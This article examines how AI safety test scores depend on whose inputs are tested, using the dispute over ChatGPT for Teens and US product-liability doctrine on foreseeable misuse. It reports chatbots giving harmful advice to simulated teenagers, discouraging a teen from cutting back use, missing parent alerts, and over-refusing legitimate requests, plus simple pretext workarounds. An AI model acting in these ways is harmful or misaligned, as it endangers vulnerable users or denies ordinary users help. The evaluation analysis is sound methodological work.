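# Whose inputs count when judging whether an AI system is unsafe

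## What does a safety test measure, and whose inputs does it use?

To test an AI system for safety, an evaluator picks a set of inputs, sends them to the system and counts the outputs that break a stated rule. For a chatbot, the inputs are messages, and the rule might forbid instructions for a crime or encouragement of self-harm. The result is usually a percentage, which developers publish in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

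An evaluator cannot test every message a person might type, and the choice of which messages to test determines much of the result. Almost any chatbot will look safe on homework questions, but many will look dangerous on messages from people whose job is to break chatbots. An input distribution is the set of inputs that a system receives, or that an evaluator tests it on, together with how often each kind occurs. A harm rate is the share of inputs from a stated distribution that lead to a harmful output under a stated scoring rule.

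### What goes into a score

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester tries to draw out bad outputs, how the tester samples and scores them, and which threat model the test assumes (who might attack the system, what they want and what means they have). Changing any of these can change the number even when the model stays the same. In practice, a score depends on the system, the inputs, the scoring rule and the testing procedure.

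A safety test can give different results for the same model depending on the system around it. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests through the bare programming interface and on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) precedes every conversation. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the requests through the interface and 99.53% on claude.ai. The failure rate through the interface was therefore 5.33%, about eleven times the 0.47% rate on claude.ai.

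Scoring rules also affect what a safety test measures. In one of Anthropic's test cases, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection, then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly and flagged such answers, but a harm reduction worker might well have passed them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a cruder problem in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and a system that helps is counted as failing the test. The judge, the person or program that marks the answers, also makes errors. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time, and the judge marks 80% of each system's outputs correctly. One system still scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes different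 kinds of mistake on each.

The result of a safety test also depends on its procedure, especially the number of attempts allowed. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 392, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a study that in effect counted its own attack as successful if any of 392 sampled answers went wrong, but allowed a rival attack only one answer per prompt. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for the rival, and concluded that its method was more effective. An attack success rate is supposed to be the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden output, but many papers instead compute the share of *goals* that an attacker eventually reaches, which is usually larger.

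Conversation length also matters. In Anthropic's child safety tests on the bare interface, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of longer conversations. The two tests use different scenarios and grading, so length may not explain the whole gap.

### The people behind the inputs

A safety tester's inputs always stand in for those of other people. The closest substitute is production data, the conversations that real users have already had with a deployed system. Developers can sample this data, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outside evaluators generally cannot, because the conversations are private. Outside evaluators therefore have to imitate what users would write.

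Developers also imitate user inputs, particularly where real examples are scarce. To test a voice product in situations too rare to sample easily, OpenAI generated prompts from its own safety policies and converted them to speech. Another method is the simulated-user test, in which an adult or a program plays a type of user, such as a 13-year-old. At Anthropic, policy experts specify the user's persona, aims and tactics. One model then writes the user's messages, adapting them as the conversation develops, and a grader assesses the replies of the model being tested. The 84% above came from this kind of test.

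Whom should the tester imitate? Four groups cover most of the answers that people give.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) presents a pilot benchmark from an industry consortium. It describes the benchmark's "typical adult user" as, roughly, someone who wants help with something ordinary and does not try to provoke a bad answer, but may get one by accident.

Vulnerable users are people who are more likely to be hurt by a given output, or to ask for something that would hurt them. They include children and people in a mental health crisis. The MLCommons pilot covered a much narrower group, adults at risk of suicide or self-harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports a consistent safety gap for highly vulnerable users across the models it examined.

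When a chatbot refuses a request, some people repeatedly rephrase it or paste in a trick from a forum. They are curious, bored or stubborn, and most have no plan to hurt anyone. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) tests roughly this level of effort, using the simple or common attacks that "an average or reasonably knowledgeable user" might try. *AILuminate* (2025), the full MLCommons benchmark that followed the pilot, includes a "knowledgeable" persona who might pose as a safety researcher to get an answer. But it defines this persona as malicious or vulnerable, so users who are merely curious have no persona of their own.

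People who intend harm range from an angry ex-partner asking basic questions to an organised team with software that generates thousands of attacks. Product liability law instead uses the category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the maker did not intend but could expect from predictable human behaviour. Any of the four groups can include some people whose use fits this definition and others whose use does not.

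The groups describe what someone is doing at a given moment better than they describe kinds of people. A student might ask for essay help in the afternoon, goad the chatbot with friends in the evening and, alone at two in the morning, ask about painkillers. The MLCommons pilot acknowledges that few people are only vulnerable or only malicious, and that a prompt does not always reveal intent. An evaluator therefore has no reliable way to measure what share of traffic comes from vulnerable users.

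Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, is the usual way to test how the system handles people who push its limits and people who attack it. Red teamers use adversarial prompts, which are inputs written or selected because they are likely to cause a failure. Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* distinguishes standard test sets, which designers try to match to the inputs a product will receive in use, from adversarial ones, which they build from inputs that could produce a bad output. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some red teamers testing a workplace assistant should act as ordinary office staff and others as an intruder who has logged in.

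A red team that finds a failure has proved that the failure exists, but many red-teaming exercises don't try to measure how often users will run into it.

### Expected harm and the worst case

To say how much harm a system does, an evaluator needs three quantities for each kind of input x: how often it occurs, f(x); how likely it is to produce a harmful output, p(x); and how bad that output would be, s(x). Expected harm is the sum of their product over all inputs:

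expected harm = Σ f(x) × p(x) × s(x)

A harm rate is the same sum with every harmful output counted as equally severe. This simplification is convenient but often wrong, since a rude joke and a usable suicide method each count as one failure.

In worst-case testing, the evaluator ignores f(x), how often each input occurs, and looks for the most damaging input that the threat model allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which an automated attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. The choice of n matters a great deal, because any system with the same nonzero chance of failure on each attempt will eventually fail if the attacker has unlimited independent attempts.

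Expected harm is the natural measure when failures are limited in size and users encounter them by accident. It works poorly when there is an adversary, because f(x), the frequency of input x, can change. For example, a strange string that no ordinary user would type has a frequency near zero until somebody posts it online.

### Two opposite errors

A system can fail by letting harm through or by over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it looks like a harmful one. For example, it might refuse a nurse who asks about a lethal dose or a novelist writing about a poisoning. A chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on every test of harmful output and be useless, so a harm rate alone is not enough to judge whether a system is well designed. The MLCommons pilot left out over-refusal for lack of resources.

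Reducing harmful responses often increases refusals of harmless requests. The system prompt that cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses on claude.ai also raised its refusals of harmless but sensitive requests, though only slightly, from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic accepted more errors on harmless requests when it released the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It tuned the safeguards conservatively and said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

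Over-refusal depends on the input distribution as much as harm does. It mostly affects people with ordinary purposes, who are nearly everybody, and a test that contains only attacks cannot detect it.

### Three scores for one system

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day. All figures in this example are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example excludes people who test the chatbot's limits, treats each conversation as one input, and ignores sampling error, the chance variation from testing only some inputs.

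| Group | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | 98.9% | 0.01% | 9,890 |
| Vulnerable users | 1% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Hostile users | 0.1% | 40% | 40,000 |
| All traffic | 100% | about 0.07% | about 70,000 |

An evaluator who samples inputs in proportion to actual traffic will report a harm rate of about 0.07%. One who gives each group a third of the test will report 14%, the plain average of the three failure rates. A red team that sends only hostile inputs will report 40%. All three results are correct, and the chatbot is the same in each test. The first evaluator measured how often the product fails in use, the second how often it fails when each group counts equally, and the third how often it fails when people are trying to make it fail.

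Benchmark designers use something close to equal weighting, though it may look artificial. *AILuminate* allots 1,000 prompts to each hazard category, regardless of how common the hazard is in real life. *Measuring What Matters* allows an uneven mix because the variation may reflect how prevalent and severe each risk is.

A failure rate of 0.07% comes to about 70,000 failures a day. Hostile users send a thousandth of the traffic but account for 57% of the failures. Vulnerable users account for 29%, but if a failure with a vulnerable user does five times the damage of any other, they bear about two-thirds of the expected harm. Over-refusal also has to be weighed against the failures a filter prevents. A stricter filter that halved the failures with hostile users would prevent 20,000 a day, but if it also turned away one in a thousand legitimate requests from typical users, it would cause almost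 99,000 wrongful refusals.

Real tests show gaps of this size. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports two results on sexual content for the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on 5.2% of prompts that OpenAI built around cases its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI also replayed a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the final reply, and estimated that about 0.07% of replies in ordinary use would break the rules. (The match with the invented figure is a coincidence.) The first rate is about 74 times the second, but the comparison is rough because the replay relied on automatic labels that OpenAI says may be imprecise for rare behaviour. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". In the GPT-6 Astra card, it gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18, which concentrate on difficult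 cases. Even a test built for one vulnerable group may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model fails in that group's ordinary use.

A developer can quote the 0.07% and a campaigner the 40%, and each can accuse the other of misleading the public. All three scores are correct but measure different things, so checking the arithmetic won't settle which one should be used to call the system unsafe, or who should decide.

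## What do developers and testers say when a failed test is disputed?

A developer whose product fails a published test can object to the inputs, the account settings or what the tester counted as a failure. OpenAI raised all three objections in October 2026, after a nonprofit rated the teenage version of ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk".

### ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections and study features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026 with the announcement *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, promising stronger safeguards and more controls for parents. Parents who link their account to their child's can also receive an alert when OpenAI's systems flag a dangerous conversation.

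Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the results of a test with more than 4,000 prompts. Common Sense Media is a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts when the new version came out. It then reran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Before publishing, the institute showed OpenAI a draft and made some factual corrections. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

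ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or extreme dieting. Most of the failures in crisis conversations were omissions, which a test that counts only harmful outputs would have missed. ChatGPT wrote something sensible but did not point the teenager to outside help, or no alert reached the parent.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers to those prompts before the launch and in 23% afterwards. The share that offered any resource (a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service) fell from 77% to 74%. But the share that urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute did not count that advice as a crisis resource, and a tester who did would have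 reported an improvement.

OpenAI answered with its own data. According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, the company said that its larger-scale figures showed more hotline resources reaching under-18 users during the period of the test. Both sides could be right. If more teenagers bring a crisis to ChatGPT, it can display more hotlines in total even while each teenager becomes less likely to see one. The mix of topics matters as well, because the institute's results moved in opposite directions:

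| Topic of the prompt | Answers naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

If half of real crisis conversations concerned suicide or self-harm and the other half concerned drugs, the institute's figures would imply that the hotline rate rose from 46% to about 68%. That split is hypothetical, but OpenAI knows something about the real mix of topics. It could settle much of the disagreement by publishing what share of teenage crisis conversations on each topic included a hotline, before and after the launch.

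Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not have caused the drop. It also acknowledges that the institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed.

**Parent alerts.** Press reports gave different counts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) has the lower number in its headline. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writing for the institute, gives four. The institute's report shows that both are correct, because the lower count covers only the period after the launch:

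| Test | Accounts | Size | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | One linked account, age 13 | 990 prompts | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| After launch | Another linked account, age 13 | 450 prompts | 2, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
| Search for the trigger | More than a dozen new linked accounts | Conversations of under five minutes to an hour | 0 |

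"Two in 450" is not a detection rate, because all the prompts came from one account and the psychiatrists had judged that 199 of them needed no crisis resource. It is also unclear how many alerts a parent should get when a child sends fifty messages about the same crisis.

To find what triggers an alert to parents, testers posed as four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. They used accounts with no history and chatted for set lengths of time. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

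OpenAI replied that most of this testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". It told Tech Times UK that checking the parent's identity before linking two accounts can take several hours, but that this wait does not apply to each alert. Once the accounts are linked, it aims to send alerts in under an hour. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, includes the institute's answer that some of its accounts had been linked long enough and others had not, but none produced a timely alert.

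The delay can explain the silence on the newest links but not on the older ones. Common Sense Media puts the required wait at about three hours and says only that "some" accounts had been linked for less time than that and "others" for longer. Silence on even a few of the older links would be enough to show a problem. If the system caught nine in ten explicit conversations and its misses were independent, the chance of silence on four accounts in a row would be one in 10,000.

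The institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is, but its evidence for this is also weak. The accounts that produced alerts were paid, while the new ones were free. The first alert after the launch dates from 28 August, three days into that round of testing, which is too soon for weeks of history to have built up unless testers had used the account before. The second dates from 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on alerts for eating disorders. To isolate the effect of history, testers would have to run the same conversation on old and new accounts of the same type, linked for the same length of time.

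Testers also sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction deliberately uses several signals, not just the age a user states, and can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI applies some extra protections, which are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens. A seven-day test therefore cannot show that the process fails. But by OpenAI's own account, a 13-year-old with an adult account may spend two weeks without the full protections, and the institute saw no change in safeguards during its seven-day test.

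Parents can set Study Hours in ChatGPT, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode. A teenager can leave that mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI confirmed that teenagers can leave the mode this way and said this was intentional, because it had designed a flexible default, not a lock. Further testing can't resolve the dispute, because the two sides agree on what the product does but disagree about what it is for.

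Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens by what a parent would expect from the launch publicity. Robbie Torney, its head of AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré (2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*) that parents would take the publicity as promising that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, will not act like a friend, and will not simply do the homework.

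Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI did not explain how its complaints about method affected the findings on friendship. When told that a teenager's friends thought she talked to it too much, ChatGPT took the worry seriously and then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same sentence it had written before the launch.

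On the day the assessment came out, OpenAI published its first figures on teenage use. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. The institute had complained that reminders hardly ever appeared, as its testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts. OpenAI's figure measures what users did after a reminder, so it does not contradict that complaint.

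### Other tests with invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also tests chatbots by posing as children, published the report *Safety Not Found* in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the main results. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple workarounds. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for an invented 13-year-old. The group also said OpenAI's system failed to notify parents in almost all cases, which agrees with what Common Sense Media found on new accounts.

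The group argues that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". Under this worst-case standard, a rate of 4% would be as much a failure as 41%, and the percentage mainly shows that the failures were easy to find. The difference between 41% and 82% is more useful because it shows how much the workarounds added.

An earlier test by the group drew a milder reply from OpenAI. For Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and recorded conversations of up to two hours about mental health, eating disorders and drugs. They then repeated the questions on a larger scale and classed 53% of 1,200 responses as harmful. After seeing the results, OpenAI said it was still refining the chatbot, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, which carries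 an Associated Press report. The group later tried OpenAI's own complaints channel and got no response to 19 out of 20 reports, according to Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

The fall from 53% to 41% between the two reports does not show that ChatGPT improved. The researchers collected the 1,200 responses through the API, which software developers use to build their own products, not through the ChatGPT site. Showing a trend would require the same prompts, access route and scoring in both years.

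The group has also used this method to test other companies. In March 2026, it and CNN tested ten chatbots using two accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that, across more than 700 responses, eight of the ten helped supposed teenagers plan violent attacks.

When the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors, the company dismissed the tested conversations as "manufactured". But developers use invented teenagers as well. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, June 2026) reported that contractors for Meta had used fake teen accounts to put high-risk prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. If that report is right, Meta found such conversations useful for learning about its rivals.

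### Four objections and the evidence each needs

Besides disputing what a feature is for, a developer can make four main objections to tests like these: the tester used the wrong product or settings, the input is rare, the tester steered the system toward the failure, or the use breaks the terms of service.

The objection that a test used **the wrong product or settings** is often the easiest to check. The difference can be large, as it was between Claude Fable 5.1's results on the bare programming interface and on claude.ai. To prove the objection, a developer must show which setting was wrong and rerun the test with the right one. If the failure disappears, the original result describes a product that the public does not use. This objection could be raised against the 53% figure in *Fake friend*, but not against the conversations that researchers recorded on ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

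In the dispute over parent alerts, OpenAI said only that most of the testing "may have" come too early. The institute could answer by publishing when each account was linked and when the conversation took place. Better still, it could rerun the test by linking twenty accounts, waiting a day and holding the same conversations.

Even a developer who wins this argument has to explain how ordinary users would know their settings were wrong. OpenAI told the institute about the three-hour wait while reviewing the draft, and only afterwards added the requirement to its help pages. A parent who linked an account in August because of a frightening conversation that evening could easily have assumed the alerts were already working.

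A developer that objects that **the input is rare** usually holds the only records that could prove it. It would need to count the real conversations that resemble the tested ones, with a separate count for the group at risk, and say how it found them and how many its method is likely to miss. An average of 15 minutes a day can't replace that count because it combines conversations about homework with conversations about crises. The institute also got no alerts in its five- and 15-minute conversations.

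Rare inputs can still come from many people. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said ChatGPT failed to direct such users to professional help 9% of the time. If those failures were spread evenly over users, they would affect 108,000 people a week. An evaluator who sampled 1,000 users at random would expect to find one or two who showed these signs, and quite possibly none whom ChatGPT had failed to direct to help.

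Testers have the same burden when they claim that their inputs are realistic. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says that the institute simulates "the way young people actually use" AI systems. Its clinicians can judge whether a prompt sounds like a teenager in trouble, but that doesn't show how many teenagers write such prompts.

A dispute about Russian propaganda shows how much a chatbot's measured failure rate can depend on the test questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network about a third of the time. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review found a rate of about 5%, using different questions and fewer chatbots. NewsGuard had based its questions on false claims already in circulation, and some of those questions imitated a person trying to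 produce propaganda. Neither set of questions was a random sample of what people ask, so neither figure shows how often ordinary users encounter propaganda.

A developer may complain that **the tester led the system on** by repeatedly rephrasing a request, inventing an innocent purpose or steering a long conversation until something went wrong. To find out how much this matters, an evaluator can send each request first plainly and then with the pretext, report both failure rates, and record which message produced the first failure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's two figures come close to such a comparison. A developer could fairly ask whether many children would use the workarounds behind the 82%, but that objection would not apply to the 41%.

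The same check works on single cases. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reports that in the watchdog's 2025 test, ChatGPT sometimes gave harmful advice only after the tester claimed to be asking for a school project or a friend. In those cases OpenAI could say that its safeguards had caught the direct request. Common Sense Media's invented 13-year-old asked openly about self-harm before disguising the request as a school project and then as a cooking question. The disguises may have made her later messages harder to recognise, but they cannot explain why her first ones produced no alert.

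A teenager who has just met a refusal has a reason to try saying "it's for a school project", which takes no technical skill. Long conversations are not necessarily a trick either. Harrison Dupré reports in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* that Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested leading chatbots on teenage mental health in November 2025 and found that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, which the testers considered closer to real teenage use. If they are right, a test made up of single questions is too easy. Checking this requires knowing how long real teenagers in distress keep talking, which again only the developer can count.

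A developer who objects that **the use breaks the terms of service** can usually prove it by pointing to the rule. OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. A 13-year-old who has permission and writes about hurting herself breaks neither rule, so the objection does not apply to the main tests of ChatGPT for Teens. It applies much better to the test with adult accounts, since a real child using one would have given a false age.

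But proof that a user broke a rule does little to show whether the product is safe for that user or whether the company could have foreseen the problem. Common Sense Media points out that OpenAI does not verify parental permission when a teenager signs up, and in its tests ChatGPT never asked for proof of age. OpenAI has also built a system to find children who registered as adults, which suggests it expected some of them to lie about their age.

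## Which kinds of misuse does product liability law hold a maker responsible for?

In product liability cases (lawsuits over injuries from defective products), most judges now ask whether the maker should have expected the way the product was used. Makers often argue that nobody should have used the product that way. Judges heard this argument long before chatbots existed, and most no longer accept it on its own.

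In the United States, state courts developed most product liability rules, so they vary from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises them in volumes called Restatements. Restatements are not binding until a court adopts them, but courts rely on them heavily.

An injured person can usually sue a product's maker for negligence, by showing that the maker was careless, or under strict liability, by showing that the product was defective. The maker's care is no defence to a strict liability claim. In *Quinn v. Ge* (2026), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of Maryland held that a person who sues over a defective design under strict liability does not have to prove, as they would in a negligence claim, that the maker owed them a duty.

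### From intended use to foreseeable misuse

Early strict liability law tied a maker's responsibility to intended use, meaning the use the maker designed and described the product for. According to In Compliance Magazine, the California Supreme Court took this approach in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), and the Second Restatement soon afterwards excluded injuries from "mishandling", "over-consumption" and "excessive use". Misuse normally defeated a claim because it meant the product had no defect, as Fischer (1979) explained.

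This approach was hard to apply to car crashes, because cars are not bought to be crashed. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a manufacturer had no duty to design for collisions. A year later, in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, the same court added that a manufacturer need not guard against "grossly careless misuse of his product by reckless drivers". In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit accepted the claimant's argument that driving on public roads includes the possibility of hitting something. The Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* in 1977.

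The Maryland Court of Appeals in *Moran v. Faberge* (1975) drew on examples in the Second Restatement that went beyond intended use. A chair maker should expect somebody to stand on the chair, and the maker of a flammable cocktail robe should expect somebody to wear it near a kitchen fire. A maker may also have to allow for unusually sensitive users if a substantial percentage of the population is allergic to an ingredient. But a maker does not have to pay a customer who insists on shoes a size too small or a buyer who splashes cleaning fluid into his eye.

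The American Law Institute approved the Third Restatement's volume on product liability in May 1997 (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, *Restatement Third, Torts*, 1997). Under the comments to its section 2, a maker can be liable for "foreseeable product misuse, alteration, and modification" (quoted in *In Compliance Magazine*). Under the same comments, some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the maker has no duty to design or warn against it.

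The New Mexico Supreme Court's current jury instruction, *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025), limits a supplier's duty to uses "for a purpose or in a manner which could reasonably be foreseen". According to the official commentary, jurors should focus on whether the risk was foreseeable, not on how much the user was to blame. The commentary gives the example of someone tying luggage to a roof rack with a strap meant for restraining a tyre, a use too remote to put to a jury.

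Popper and Adler argue in *The Misuse of Product Misuse* that if a use is reasonably foreseeable, the fact that the maker intended the product to be used differently should neither defeat a lawsuit nor limit what the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can do.

### How a court decides that a design is defective

Section 2 of the Third Restatement covers three kinds of defect. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, as when a screw is loose, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A product can also be defective because of its design or because of inadequate warnings. For a design defect, the claimant has to establish three things under the text that Steenson (1998) reprints in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*:

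1. The product posed foreseeable risks of harm. Misuse enters the test here, because a risk that arises only from unforeseeable use does not count.
2. The maker, or another company in the chain of distribution, could have reduced those risks with a reasonable alternative design, such as a guard or a different latch.
3. Leaving out the alternative made the product "not reasonably safe".

The third step requires a comparison of costs and benefits. New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions quote a narrow version, in which jurors decide whether the maker's failure to adopt the proposed feature was "on balance, right or wrong". They don't have to decide whether the product as a whole does more good than harm. The claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury. Some states are less demanding about the second step. Steenson points out that in Minnesota, claimants don't have to prove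 a feasible alternative as part of their basic case.

*Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* arose from a fire in November 1993. Two-year-old Jerome Campbell took a disposable lighter with no child-resistant feature from his mother's handbag and set fire to some linen. The fire killed him, his mother and another of her children.

In *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania assessed the negligence claim with a five-part state test that largely overlaps with the Restatement's. The court considered the relationship between the parties, the usefulness of the maker's conduct, the size and foreseeability of the risk, the consequences of imposing a duty, and the public interest.

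According to Consumer Product Safety Commission figures cited by the claimant's expert, children playing with butane lighters started fires that killed 120 people a year and injured 750. The fires cost an estimated $300 million to $375 million a year, or 60 to 75 cents for every lighter sold. On these figures, a feature that prevented half the fires would be worth adding if it cost less than about 30 cents a lighter, ignoring any inconvenience to adults. The expert said the feature's cost would be nominal, and the court saw no evidence that a lighter was more useful without it. The court allowed the negligence claim to go to a jury.

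The strict liability claim failed. According to the lead opinion, a product had to be safe only for its intended user, and nobody intended a two-year-old to use a lighter. The claimant replied that a small child was a foreseeable user, but the lead opinion held that foreseeability belonged to the law of negligence.

In a separate opinion in *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters*, Justice Newman would also have rejected the negligence claim. She quoted an earlier court's warning that such a duty would make nearly every manufacturer of household tools negligent, since knives, saws and drills are also dangerous to unsupervised children. Weighing a safer design's benefits against its drawbacks makes that result less likely, because a child-resistant lighter still works, while a knife too blunt to hurt a child would be useless in the kitchen.

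Pennsylvania's rule about intended users may no longer hold. The state's Supreme Court restated it in 2006, limiting strict liability to a product's "intended use by an intended user". But in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), the court overruled the 1978 decision that had supplied much of the rule's reasoning. CLM's *Pennsylvania Product Liability Resources* treats the rule as open to doubt.

### Speeding drivers and scented candles

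In June 1976, Shelby Leleux drove his new Mercury Cougar along a Louisiana back road at more than 100 miles per hour. After about six minutes, the tread came off a rear tyre. The crash killed Leleux and seriously injured his passenger.

Goodyear had designed and tested the tyres for speeds up to about 85 miles per hour. When it ran tyres of this type at 95 to 100 miles per hour for half an hour, about 10% failed. Ford knew that its 425-horsepower car could exceed the tyres' safe speed, but still fitted them as standard and marketed the car to young drivers.

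Ford argued that driving at this speed was misuse. In *Lebouef v. the Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), the Fifth Circuit replied that "normal use", the phrase in Louisiana's rule, covered all reasonably foreseeable uses. It did not matter that speeding was illegal, because the court said it would be "blinking reality" to hold that Ford could not have expected buyers to speed occasionally. Leleux was also drunk, but the trial judge had found that his drinking did not contribute to the accident.

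The accident in *Moran* was much more unusual than speeding. In June 1969, two teenage girls in a Maryland basement noticed that a candle had no scent, so one of them poured Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto it, just below the flame. The cologne was about 82% alcohol, and its vapour could ignite at 73°F, roughly room temperature. It burst into flame and burned the other girl, 17-year-old Nancy Moran, on the neck and chest.

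The jury awarded Moran $27,000, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. An intermediate court agreed with him, finding no evidence that Fabergé should have foreseen anyone using its cologne in this way. The Maryland Court of Appeals restored the verdict. It held that the harm only had to fall within a "general field of danger" that Fabergé should have anticipated, even if the company could not have foreseen the pouring itself. People keep both cologne and flames at home, so a jury could find that Fabergé should have expected them to come into contact somehow, for example when someone struck a match at a dressing table.

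Foreseeability in this sense concerns the kind of conduct and the kind of danger, so even a very rare accident can be foreseeable. The evidence showed that Tigress had gone 27 years without an accident. The court allowed jurors to consider that record but did not treat it as decisive.

How often an accident happens matters more when a court balances the probability and seriousness of harm against the cost of precautions, as the judges in *Moran* described. This is close to comparing an AI system's expected harm with the cost of a fix. A very rare accident adds little to the expected harm, but may still justify a precaution that costs almost nothing. By the same logic, a developer who shows that a test prompt is rare has given a reason to assign it little weight, but would need a further reason to exclude it.

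It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the conduct. "Pouring cologne on a candle to scent it" sounds unforeseeable, but the same act described as "bringing cologne near a flame" sounds almost inevitable. The court quoted the legal scholar William Prosser, who observed that in one sense almost nothing is entirely unforeseeable, and in another no event is entirely foreseeable, because nobody can predict every detail.

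American courts have often disagreed about similar accidents. *Moran* cites a 1946 case in which judges ruled that a maker could not have foreseen a housewife splashing cleaning fluid into her eye. It also cites a 1958 case in which a jury could find that a maker should have foreseen paint getting into the eye of a painter's helper.

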